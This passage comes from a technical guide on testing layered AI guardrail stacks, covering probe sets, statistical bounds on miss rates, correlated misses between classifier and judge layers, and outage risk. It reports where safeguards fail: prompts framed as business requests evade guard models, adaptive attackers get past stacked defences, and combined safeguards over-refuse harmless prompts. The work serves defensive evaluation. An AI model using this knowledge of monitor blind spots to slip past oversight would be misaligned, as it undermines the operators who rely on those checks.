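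About half the set should be harmless probes because, as *Omni-UBench* (2026) warns, a guardrail can get a high safety score by blocking indiscriminately. The best harmless probes, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, look like harmful ones. XSTest has 250 safe prompts with words that often appear in unsafe requests, along with 200 unsafe prompts. It is one of three public datasets that Artificial Analysis used to compare guardrail models.

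People have to check the labels. If three of 300 probes labeled "harmful" are actually harmless, a stack that makes no errors will answer those three and appear to have a 1% miss rate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used only questions whose right answer no reasonable reviewer would dispute. This is a good rule for any probe that can stop a release. Operators can keep borderline requests in a separate group and track how the results change.

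Published sets may leave out the most dangerous subjects. Kaplan, for example, excluded chemical and biological weapons from the harmful requests he took from a public benchmark. An operator who needs probes on these subjects may have to write them, and should let very few people read them. CI software often prints the input of a failed test in a log that every engineer can open, so for these probes it should print only an identifier.

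Probes also lose value as they become known. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark that keeps its test items private, explains that public items tend to end up in the training data of later models, which raises scores without real improvement. A private set can lose value in the same way if engineers retrain a classifier on the probes it missed.

*RADE* (2026) therefore recommends testing each update on both a persistent set and a fresh one. In a probe set, the persistent part can include every request that got through, and engineers can read it to find out what went wrong. A separate team should write the fresh part, keep it hidden, and tell the engineers only the totals. The team might replace a quarter of the hidden probes each month and move the replaced ones to the persistent part. It should also run the new probes on the build already in production, because a rise in misses may only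 mean that the new probes are harder.

### Zero misses in n probes

Suppose the layers that are still on have a joint miss rate of p, and the harmful probes are independent random draws from the requests of interest. The probability that all n probes are blocked is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true miss rate were any higher, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time.

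| Harmful probes, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 300 probes in the first row cover ten categories, with only 30 in each. If the guardrail misses none of them, its overall miss rate is probably below 1%, but its miss rate for biology alone could still be 9%.

A passing test cannot show that a guardrail's miss rate is very low. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100,000 has a 37% chance of answering 100,000 prompts without giving a harmful answer.

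Published results often lack the numbers needed for this calculation. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on advanced models and found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported 0% may not be an exact zero. It could mean no harmful outcomes in 20 trials or, after rounding, four in 1,000.

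### Choosing a pass mark

If any miss fails the build, a stack with a true miss rate of 1% will pass a test of 300 random probes only 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9% of the time. If the operator considers 1% acceptable, the test will block about 95% of releases with that miss rate, and engineers will be tempted to delete the probes that fail.

The operator should state a tolerance first and derive the pass mark from it. Suppose the operator tolerates a 5% miss rate with one layer off and runs 300 probes. The test should then allow at most eight misses, so that a stack whose true miss rate is exactly 5% has less than a 5% chance of passing. If the test allowed 15 misses, which is 5% of 300, that stack would pass 57% of the time.

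| True miss rate | Fails if no misses are allowed | Fails if 8 are allowed | Fails if 15 are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 1% | 95% | 0.4% | Almost never |
| 2% | 99.8% | 15% | Less than 0.1% |
| 5% | Almost always | 97% | 43% |

A 5% tolerance might be fine for insults but is far too high for biological weapons. Kaur shows how to calculate the amount of evidence needed from how bad a mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the operator starts out thinking that harm rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. It then takes 915 test prompts with no harmful response to justify a release. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it takes 9,204.

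These calculations apply only to the hidden part. Once engineers have fixed the failures in the persistent part, a clean result there no longer estimates the miss rate on other requests. That part can have a stricter rule that blocks the release whenever the new build misses a probe the previous build caught, until someone has explained the miss.

Similar probes also provide less information than independent ones. Kaur gives the standard correction, in which m is the number of probes in each family of similar wordings and ρ is the correlation between their results:

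effective number of probes = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 300 probes in families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 158. Kaur treats this as a rough guide, but the effect can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. Treating the translations of a question as related made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 items gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. An operator who translates each probe into ten languages covers more languages but gets much less than ten times the evidence.

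Automatic judges also make errors. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of refusals as harmful, even a perfect guardrail stack has a 95% chance of failing a 300-probe test that allows no misses. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) accounts for such errors when testing whether the true failure rate exceeds a stated tolerance.

### Random answers and repeated runs

Repeated runs help catch occasional harmful answers. If a probe gets a harmful answer 10% of the time, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, while ten runs have a 35% chance.

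Repeating a probe, however, doesn't add a new request to the test. Ten clean runs of 300 probes give 3,000 answers but don't support the 0.1% bound, because the answers cover only 300 requests. Kaur found that Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, mixes the two counts. The card reports harmful results for four of 328 prompts, but each prompt had five answers, so readers can't calculate from that figure what share of the 1,640 answers was harmful.

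Miller advises against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are) to make results repeatable, because this changes the model's behaviour and can even make the score less precise. It could also hide a danger, since a model that gives a harmful answer 40% of the time at the normal temperature might always refuse at zero.

The amount of reasoning a model does before answering also matters. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. The experiment used small models and deliberately bad training data, but it is a good reason to run the probe set at every reasoning setting available to users.

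### Comparing two builds

A new build usually replaces one that already works, so the operator can run both on the same probes. Suppose the old build misses 10 of 300 harmful probes and the new one misses 18. If these results came from two separate sets of probes, the difference could easily be chance, because two equally good builds would differ by at least this much about 12% of the time.

The individual probes tell more. Suppose both builds miss the same nine, the old build misses one that the new build blocks, and the new build misses nine that the old one blocked. McNemar's test uses only the probes whose result changed. With b = 9 new misses and c = 1 new block,

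χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 64 / 10 = 6.4

which is above 3.84, the usual limit for significance at the 5% level. With so few changes, an exact calculation is better. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split of 9 to 1 or worse would happen about 2% of the time. The new build is probably worse.

Some results will change even if the build doesn't. Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to see how much difference is noise. Running the old build twice would show the operator how many of 300 probe results normally change.

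A significance test should not decide a release by itself. If the new build misses five probes that the old one blocked and blocks none that the old one missed, an exact test gives a p-value of 6%, which is not significant. Yet the service may now answer five harmful requests that it used to block. Engineers should run each of the five several more times and find the cause of any that keep failing. *RADE* similarly treats changed outcomes as requests to inspect, since a change may be an improvement.

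### False alarms from many categories

An overall score can hide a failure in one category. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found clear shifts in two of seven kinds of behaviour while the overall score did not change. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) also found in *Test Before You Deploy* that tests aimed at specific risks can uncover problems that overall scores miss.

But testing every category separately causes false alarms. With 21 categories and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, each release has a 66% chance of at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the limit for each category to 0.24% and makes real failures very hard to detect. If 300 harmful probes are divided among 21 categories, each category has about 14. To reach the limit, ten of those would have to change from blocked to missed, with none changing the other way.

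A second run works better. The operator can flag a category at the 5% level, test it again with fresh probes, and fail the build only if it is flagged twice. This lowers the chance of any false alarm in a release to about 5%, and the second run can use many more probes because it covers only the flagged categories.

### Ten guardrail models on public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) shows how much a familiar test set can overstate a classifier's performance. The study compared ten publicly available guardrail models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. The models should have blocked 935 of the prompts and allowed 510. Of the total, 1,300 prompts came from public datasets and 145 were new. Many of the harmful new prompts were presented as business or research requests.

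Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, had the highest overall accuracy at 85.3%, followed by WildGuard-7B at 82.8% and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B at 81.0%. Young reports that all the models did worse on the new prompts and gives separate figures for nine of them. The last two columns below are estimates for harmful prompts only, calculated from the study's totals.

| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful blocked, public (estimate) | Harmful blocked, new (estimate) |
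|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
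| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The accuracy columns exaggerate the fall for some models, because 38% of the public prompts were harmless but only 7% of the new ones. A classifier that allows almost everything gets credit for the harmless prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B appears to lose 26 points, yet it blocked about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both groups. For the three best models the fall is real and very large. (The estimates are approximate, partly because the study's counts by source add up to 1,545 instead of 1,445.)

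Young suspects that some models had seen the public prompts in training but cannot prove it. The new prompts may also fall outside what the classifiers learned to block. Some are social engineering attempts that sound like ordinary office questions. *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (2026) found that fine-tuned guardrail models adapt poorly to policies that differ from the ones they were trained on. The new set was also small, with a margin of error of 8.2 points, and all the prompts were single messages in English.

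Two of the models sometimes answered the prompt instead of judging it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. A CI test should count such a response as a missing verdict.

Results from 2026 support the main finding, though the size of the fall varies. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained activation probes on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, a malicious prompt scored higher than a harmless one in 99.6% of pairs. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested on it, this fell to 91.2%, so about 22 times as many pairs were in the wrong order. One reason is that the probes had partly learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from.

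*GuardNet* (2026) reports a larger drop for one detector, from a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data to zero on 200 unseen prompts. However, this appears to be a detector that Fomin describes as specializing in prompt injection, and the unseen prompts came from a collection of harmful and harmless requests, so it may not have been built for that task. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a much smaller drop. Its model caught 80.6% of a set of attacks, and 78.4% after the removal of a category that overlapped with the model's training data.

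A large public test can measure a classifier's performance on existing datasets very precisely without necessarily showing how it handles new requests. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, for example, used 79,331 samples, all from four existing datasets.

### Known requests and people who adapt

A pass on the persistent part of the probe set shows that the new build still blocks the harmful requests that the old one blocked. This helps detect outages, because a failed classifier or a broken fallback usually affects many requests at once, including familiar ones.

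A pass on the hidden part also puts a likely upper limit on the miss rate, but only for requests similar to those probes. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found little resemblance. Most of those queries were ordinary use, so the harmful prompts may still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could be used to check this.

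Neither part shows that the layers can resist someone who adapts. If a stack misses 1% of harmful requests, a person who sends 300 independent ones has a 95% chance of getting at least one answer, even without learning anything from the refusals. A person who does learn bases each request on how the last one failed, so the miss rate on a fixed set of probes doesn't apply. Fomin cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences.

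Operators need skilled testers to measure this kind of resistance, and the evidence builds up slowly. Kaur counts a tester's whole campaign as one trial, however many requests it contains, because each request depends on the ones before. By the formula for zero misses, five independent campaigns that all fail give an upper bound of 45% on the chance that the next one succeeds.

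## Whether different layers miss the same requests

An operator who knows each layer's miss rate may be tempted to calculate the joint miss rate instead of measuring it. The usual method is to multiply. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give an example with made-up rates. The model fails to refuse 40% of a certain kind of attack, the input classifier misses 30% and the output filter misses 50%, so all three together miss

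0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6%

This works only if the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one layer doesn't make a miss by the next more likely. Darapaneni and colleagues give reasons to doubt that. The same text tends to fool classifiers from the same family of models. If an input classifier can't read Telugu typed in Latin letters, the output classifier probably can't either.

Nothing is down in such a case, so no health check will fail. The stack simply protects users less than the operator thinks.

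### The exact formula for two layers

If two layers judge the same requests and miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the harmful ones, then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent, 1 if both layers miss exactly the same requests, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

The formula is exact. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, the product of the two layers' values is 1 only when both miss, so the average product is the joint miss rate. The average of a product always equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is the second term above.

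The table gives the joint miss rate for two equally good layers.

| Correlation | Each misses 10% | Each misses 1% | Each misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 0.41% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

If two layers tend to miss the same requests, multiplying their miss rates underestimates how often both miss, and the error is proportionally larger for better layers. With a correlation of only 0.1 between their misses, the joint miss rate is about twice the product when each layer misses 10% of requests, but about a hundred times the product when each misses 0.1%.

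### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority result. Engineers had already used two-version systems in an Airbus and on Swedish railways. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a 1984 experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version then ran on a million random test cases.

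Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. Yet on some test cases eight programs failed at once. If programs this reliable had failed independently, the chance of that happening even once in the million test cases would have been less than one in a billion.

Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, quotes Knight and Leveson's conclusion that the data rule out independence at the 99% confidence level, at least for this program. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

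The students had worked separately, but in a questionnaire they named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest. *Design Diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a model by Eckhardt and Lee in which some inputs are harder than others for whoever writes the program, so failures concentrate on the hard ones even if the teams never communicate.

The same reasoning applies to guardrails. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy and each of two layers misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each layer misses 80%. Suppose also that, on any given request, one layer's result has no influence on the other's. Each layer misses 9.8% overall, so multiplying predicts a joint miss rate of 1%. The true figure is

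0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 6.4%

Almost all of that comes from the hard requests. In this model the correlation disappears only if every request is equally hard.

In a later model by Littlewood and Miller, the teams can use different methods, so inputs that are hard for one may be easy for the other. The correlation between their failures can then fall to zero or below. Engineers sometimes try to achieve this by design. In a nuclear reactor, one shutdown system might measure temperature and another pressure, much as an input classifier checks the request and an output classifier checks the answer. Littlewood and colleagues think this is a good way to improve reliability, but they still expect positively correlated failures, because a situation that is difficult for one system is often difficult for the other. They knew of no practical way to estimate the correlation other than testing the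 whole system extensively.

### Rules and judges

Yang measured the correlation for safeguards on AI agents, using the 1,119 proposed actions from the model-version comparison. A safeguard should block 560 of them. One of the five layers is a set of 174 rules that each check the action's text for a pattern. The other four use GPT-5.5 and three Claude models as judges.

The table compares two pairs. The correlations follow from the formula above.

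| Pair | Missed alone | Product | Missed by both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | −0.02 |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 0.43 |

Multiplying the miss rates of the rules and the judge gives a good estimate of how often both miss the same action. For two judges, the true rate is almost five times the product. Haiku missed about half of the actions that Opus missed.

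To compare such pairs, Yang calculates the number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the layers' miss rates)

The geometric mean of two miss rates is √(p₁p₂). The result is the number of independent layers, each with that typical miss rate, that would do as well as the real stack. For the two pairs it is

ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119 = 2.06

ln 0.0518 / ln 0.105 = 1.32

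The rules and the judge together count as two full layers, while the second judge adds only about a third of a layer. If the other layer also missed every request that the better layer missed, the measure would be 1 for the two judges and 1.06 for the rules and the judge. The second value is slightly above 1 because the rules and the judge have different miss rates, so Yang reports this minimum alongside every result.

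Other pairs gave similar results. When only a block counted as a catch, every pair of judges was worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, while the rules paired with any judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09. All four judges together were worth only 1.65. Using models from different companies hardly helped, since pairing a DeepSeek judge with each of the others gave 1.26 to 1.43. The difference between the two kinds of pair remained when Yang repeated the test with fixed model versions.

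The near-perfect result for the rules may be too favorable because it combines three collections of test cases. Within the individual collections, the odds that a judge missed an action were roughly 1.7 to 4 times as high when the rules had also missed it. None of these differences is statistically significant, but all are in the same direction. Combining the data can hide such a link because the rules did worst on a collection where most of the judges did better than usual.

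Yang also tried to show that any dependence between the rules and the judges was small, but could not for any pair. Yang found no sign of dependence in the combined data, but that is weaker than evidence of independence.

### A better rule layer that added nothing

Operators usually choose a layer by how well it performs alone. To test whether this predicts how much the layer adds to a stack, Yang took each of the four possible sets of three judges, added one more layer, and counted the harmful actions that only the new layer caught. The table sums the results across the four sets, so the same action can count more than once.

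| Layer added to three judges | Missed alone | Extra catches |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with an extra pack for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

All counts here are strict. Adding the cloud pack reduced the rules' misses by a fifth, but the stack as a whole caught nothing new. Nearly all the pack's new catches were in one collection, and all four judges had already caught every one of those. The crude pattern list missed most harmful actions but caught a few that the judges had missed.

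An operator who tested only the rules would have called the pack a clear improvement. The pack would help during an outage of the judges, when the rules work alone, but it does not improve the full stack on these cases. Yang warns against assuming that other rule packs would also be redundant, because the result comes from one pack and fewer than 20 newly caught actions.

### Rules on unfamiliar data

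The rules' overall miss rate was 13.4%, but it varied widely between collections. The rules missed about 6% in each of two collections, one that had been used to tune them and another where the project team had seen failures and added rules in response. In the third collection, which covers cloud systems and other areas the rules were not written for, they missed 46 of 87, or 52.9%.

A layer can therefore be independent and still not be much use. If the rules miss half of all harmful actions, whether or not the judge catches them, they only halve the judge's misses. The multiplication-equivalent measure doesn't show this, because it compares the joint miss rate with the layers' own miss rates, however high those are. An operator needs both this measure and each layer's own miss rate, ideally for each category of harm.

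Yang's original cases all came from the project that produced the rules, so Yang also tested the layers on 558 risky code snippets from another team. Every layer missed most of them. On a scale where 0 means that two layers' misses overlap completely and 1 means that they are independent, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the original cases. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19, so a judge's misses still overlapped less with the rules' misses than with another judge's.

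### Verdicts that send an action to a human

A judge in Yang's study could also answer "review", which sends the action to a person. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more often than any other layer. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a review counts as a catch, much better than the other judges, but an ordinary 9.8% if a review counts as a miss.

Counting reviews as catches reversed five of the study's conclusions, each time in GPT-5.5's favour. For example, adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges appeared to catch 21 more harmful actions, but eight of those catches were reviews.

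Whether to count a review as a catch depends on whether the service holds the action until a person decides. If it does, and that person is reliable, a review is close to a catch. If the action goes ahead while the review waits in a queue, the review stops nothing. Reviewers can also be unavailable, so an operator who counts reviews as catches should monitor how long reviews wait and run a switch-off test in which no reviewer responds.

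### Seven safeguards under attack

Yang's study used a fixed set of harmful actions, so nobody was searching for ones that every layer would miss. In *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) used an automated attacker that adapted to the defences. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and tested them with 100 harmful requests. The safeguards were two statistical text filters, a guard classifier, two activation probes, an added instruction to refuse, and a check that runs slightly altered copies of each prompt. The figures here come from the revised version of the study, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards*.

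Alotaibi and colleagues point out that "do these safeguards fail together?" can mean three different things, and they measured each.

A correlation between two safeguards can mean that they fail on the same harmful requests when attacked separately. Excluding the guard classifier, the correlation averaged 0.585 across 15 pairs. The team also attacked the unprotected model twice, and those two sets of results had a correlation of 0.62. The average of 0.585 seems high, but it therefore shows no more overlap between safeguards than between two attacks on the model without any.

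Most of the correlation arose because the model answers some requests much more readily than others. Adjusting for this lowered the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. On Llama-2, which refuses more often, the same adjustment lowered the correlation by only 34%.

Missing the same requests can also mean failing on exactly the same text, which is the sense the formula for the joint miss rate uses. Alotaibi and colleagues ran 800 prompts past every safeguard. The results of one text filter and one activation probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked anything, so both matched the unprotected model. This correlation could be mistaken for a shared blind spot, and two layers that were down would also produce it. The researchers recommend running the unprotected model on the same prompts to reveal any safeguard that changes nothing.

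Finally, it can mean that the stack fails when the attacker targets it as a whole. The team tested six safeguards, leaving out the guard classifier because it was so strong that it hid the effect of the others. Based on the requests on which all six had failed separately, the attacker was expected to succeed 47% of the time, but it succeeded 57% of the time against the assembled stack. The best single safeguard allowed 65%, so adding the other five lowered the attacker's success rate by only about seven percentage points. The team also assembled four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

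### Refusals that no single safeguard caused

The full stack also refused more harmless prompts than the separate tests predicted. When the team tested the seven safeguards separately, 60 of 100 harmless prompts drew a refusal from at least one of them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that every safeguard had let through on its own. It refused 398 of the 400 harmless prompts in a second set.

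These extra refusals arise because some safeguards affect the model's behavior as well as returning verdicts. The added instruction changes what the model writes, and the altered copies change what it reads, so together they can cause a refusal that neither causes alone. Combining logged verdicts, as in the quick calculation for switch-off tests, would miss these refusals.

### A guard classifier against two attackers

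The guard classifier was less effective against a second attack method than against the first, which had made it look like the only safeguard worth having. With the classifier in place, the first method, an automated attacker, succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 74% against the unprotected model. The second method succeeded 19% of the time, even though it made about a thirtieth as many attempts.

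Alotaibi and colleagues stress that 81% of the second attacker's attempts failed against the guarded model, but 78% also failed against the unprotected model. The comparison is rough because the attacker searched separately in each case and had more chances against the guard. Even so, the guard seems to have added little protection against this method.

The correlation between two layers' misses, like each layer's miss rate, can change with the kind of attack, so values measured against one kind may be wrong for the next.

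### Agreement between the two studies

Neither study is strong evidence about a large commercial service. Yang tested ready-made judges on fixed cases, mostly from one project. Alotaibi and colleagues used two small open models, 100 harmful requests and an automatic grader. One of the researchers checked 618 answers, mostly ones that were difficult for the grader, and the grader had missed almost a third of those the researcher considered harmful. Their method also works badly for the strong classifiers that operators rely on most, because those produce too few misses to calculate a correlation.

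Both studies found that layers often fail on the same requests, and that the difficulty of those requests explains much of the overlap. Yang estimates that difficulty explains 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on the method. Neither study could establish what explains the rest. The layers may share a weakness, or the measure of difficulty may be too crude.

The two studies seem to disagree about simple text checks. Yang's rules were the best addition to a judge, while the text filters in the other study did nothing against one of the attacks. But the rules and filters work differently, and Yang's cases did not change in response to the rules. Yang acknowledges that an attacker who knows the rules could avoid all of them. Adding rules to a classifier probably helps against careless misuse, but much less against a determined expert.

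Yang also notes that the judges' correlations are similar to the 0.30 to 0.75 that Alotaibi and colleagues reported for their safeguards. This adds little support because that range comes from the first version of their study, in which attacks on different safeguards could share the same random choices. This made the results look more alike than they were. After correcting this, the team could no longer attribute the correlations to the safeguards.

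Both studies recommend measuring the assembled stack. Yang would first choose layers that work in different ways, such as rules and a language model. Alotaibi and colleagues are more doubtful that correlations can guide the choice of layers, because the differences between pairs of layers in their data were too small to trust.

### Estimating the correlation from a probe set

If a switch-off test records every layer's verdict on every probe, the operator can calculate ρ without collecting more data. The operator counts how many harmful probes each layer missed and how many both missed, then solves the formula for ρ.

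For fairly weak layers, 300 probes are enough to detect a serious overlap in what they miss. If two layers each miss 10.5% of the probes, they should both miss the same three or so if their misses are independent, and about 16 if their misses are as correlated as those of Haiku and Opus were.

Shared misses are much harder to detect when the layers are good. If each layer misses 1%, a correlation of 0.43 raises the joint miss rate from 0.01% to 0.44%, which is 44 times as high, but the test still has a 27% chance of finding no joint misses. Similarly, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs, no practical experiment can justify assuming that separate versions fail independently.

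The better layer's miss rate is a safer figure for the whole stack because it doesn't assume that the layers fail independently. If two layers only allow or block, and both check the same requests, the share that both miss can't exceed the share that the better one misses alone. If one misses 1% and the other 2%, both miss at most 1% of the requests, while multiplying the rates gives 0.02%. An operator might accept a figure close to the product for insults after a reasonable amount of testing, but for biological weapons it is wiser to plan with the 1% until there is direct evidence that the stack does better.

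## How much harm one outage lets through

A joint miss rate describes only layers that are running. During an outage, the operator has to leave out the layer that is down and use the rate for the rest:

harmful requests passed = harmful requests per hour × hours down × joint miss rate of the layers still working

If a route receives 200 harmful requests an hour and a layer is down for three hours, 600 harmful requests arrive during the outage. The table applies the miss rates that Yang measured to these requests.

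| Layers still working | Joint miss rate | Harmful requests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 600 |
| One judge | 10.5% | 63 |
| Two similar judges | 5.2% | 31 |
| One judge and the rules | 1.3% | 8 |

### The layer that is left

A service with one judge and the rules normally lets 8 of the 600 through. If the rules fail, 63 get through. If the judge fails, only the rules are left, and they miss 13.4%, so 80 get through. On the cloud cases that the rules were not written for, 317 would get through.

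A service with two similar judges normally lets 31 through, about four times as many as the service with a judge and rules. But if an outage leaves either service with only one judge, 63 get through. With two layers, the harm during an outage depends on how well the remaining layer works alone, because independent misses help only when at least two layers are running.

With more than two layers, the harm an outage lets through depends heavily on which layer fails. Yang's three Claude judges together missed 26 of 560 harmful actions, and adding the rules reduced that to 4. At those rates, about 4 of the 600 requests would get past all four layers. Losing one judge would raise this to at most 10, while losing the rules would raise it to 28. The layer that works differently from the others therefore deserves the most careful monitoring.

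### Traffic and time

These figures assume that real traffic resembles Yang's test cases and that the request rate stays the same. Attackers who notice an outage will send more requests. If they notice after one hour and the rate rises tenfold, the route receives 4,200 harmful requests in three hours instead of 600, and a single judge lets through 441 of them. The miss rate may also rise as attackers learn which requests the judge misses. Some services, such as Azure OpenAI, report missing verdicts in their responses, where attackers can see them as well as honest developers.

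The length of the outage varies more than anything else in the formula. If one layer fails completely and the gateway starts refusing requests when the first page goes out, 52 seconds later, the surviving judge will have let through about 0.3 harmful requests. If the outage lasted eleven months, the judge would let through almost 170,000.

The operator should also run the calculation separately for each category, because 63 insults and 63 answers about biological weapons are very different amounts of harm. If one dangerous biology request arrives per day and the surviving layer misses 10.5% of them, a three-hour outage has about a 1.3% chance of letting one through. An eleven-month outage would let through about 35.

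### Outages that overlap

All 600 requests get through only if every layer is down at once. In the earlier example of two parallel layers, each down 0.1% of the time, independent outages overlapped for about 32 seconds a year.

Now suppose that 10% of each layer's downtime comes from causes that take down both. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor, β. If q is the share of time that each layer is down, then

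time with both down = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers shared outages, and the second covers separate outages that happen to overlap. With q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, both layers are down for about 53 minutes a year, a hundred times as long as they would be if their outages were independent. Only 26 seconds of this comes from the second term.

In this model a shared cause takes down every layer, so a third layer with the same weakness would remove only those 26 seconds of overlap. Reducing β to 1% would cut the overlap to about 6 minutes. To protect against outages, an operator with two layers on the same cluster should separate them before paying for a third.

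The 10% figure for β is an assumption. *Typical Common Cause?* gives generic values from a guide for nuclear plants, with 70% confidence that β is at most 5.2% and 95% confidence that it is at most 18.1%. At those two values, the two layers here would both be down for 28 and 95 minutes a year, respectively.

There appears to be no published value of β for guardrail layers. It could easily be higher than for nuclear plants, because a bad software change can reach every server within minutes, while pumps and valves often wear out one at a time. At β = 50%, both layers would be down for more than four hours a year. An operator can roughly estimate β from its own incident records by dividing the time both layers were down by the time one of them was down.

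As guardrail layers get better, outages account for a larger share of the harmful requests that get through. At 200 an hour, the route receives 1.75 million harmful requests a year. A judge and the rules would miss about 21,900 of these without any outages, and a 53-minute outage of both would add 177, less than 1%. A stack that missed only 0.01% would let through 175 a year, and the same outage would double that.

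### Shared causes and their remedies

| Shared cause | Effect on several layers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | Every layer that obeys it skips the request | A separate exemption for each layer, with its own approver and an expiry date |
| One configuration push | A bad file reaches all layers within minutes | Staggered releases, one layer at a time |
| One computing cluster | A power, network or capacity failure stops them all | Separate hosting, with spare capacity in each place |
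| One base model | A bad update breaks every classifier built on it | Different kinds of layer, fixed versions and separate update dates |
| One logging system | A full disk stalls every layer that waits to write its log, or silences all the alarms | Logging that can't delay a verdict, and a separate path for the coverage counters |

A second copy of a layer doesn't protect against a bad configuration file. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket on its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software produced a number too big for the system, so the computer shut down and passed control to an identical backup. The backup shut down for the same reason a few milliseconds later.

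Staggered releases help only if the gap between them is longer than it takes to notice a fault in the first layer. Monitoring can reveal a crash within minutes. In the earlier example where one server in ten had lost its classifier, synthetic probes took more than 11 hours on average to detect the fault, so a day is a sensible minimum gap. A wrong threshold can take much longer to notice. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, a post by a software practitioner, recommends first running each new version in shadow mode beside the old one and checking where their verdicts differ. This can reveal a wrong threshold before the new version goes live.

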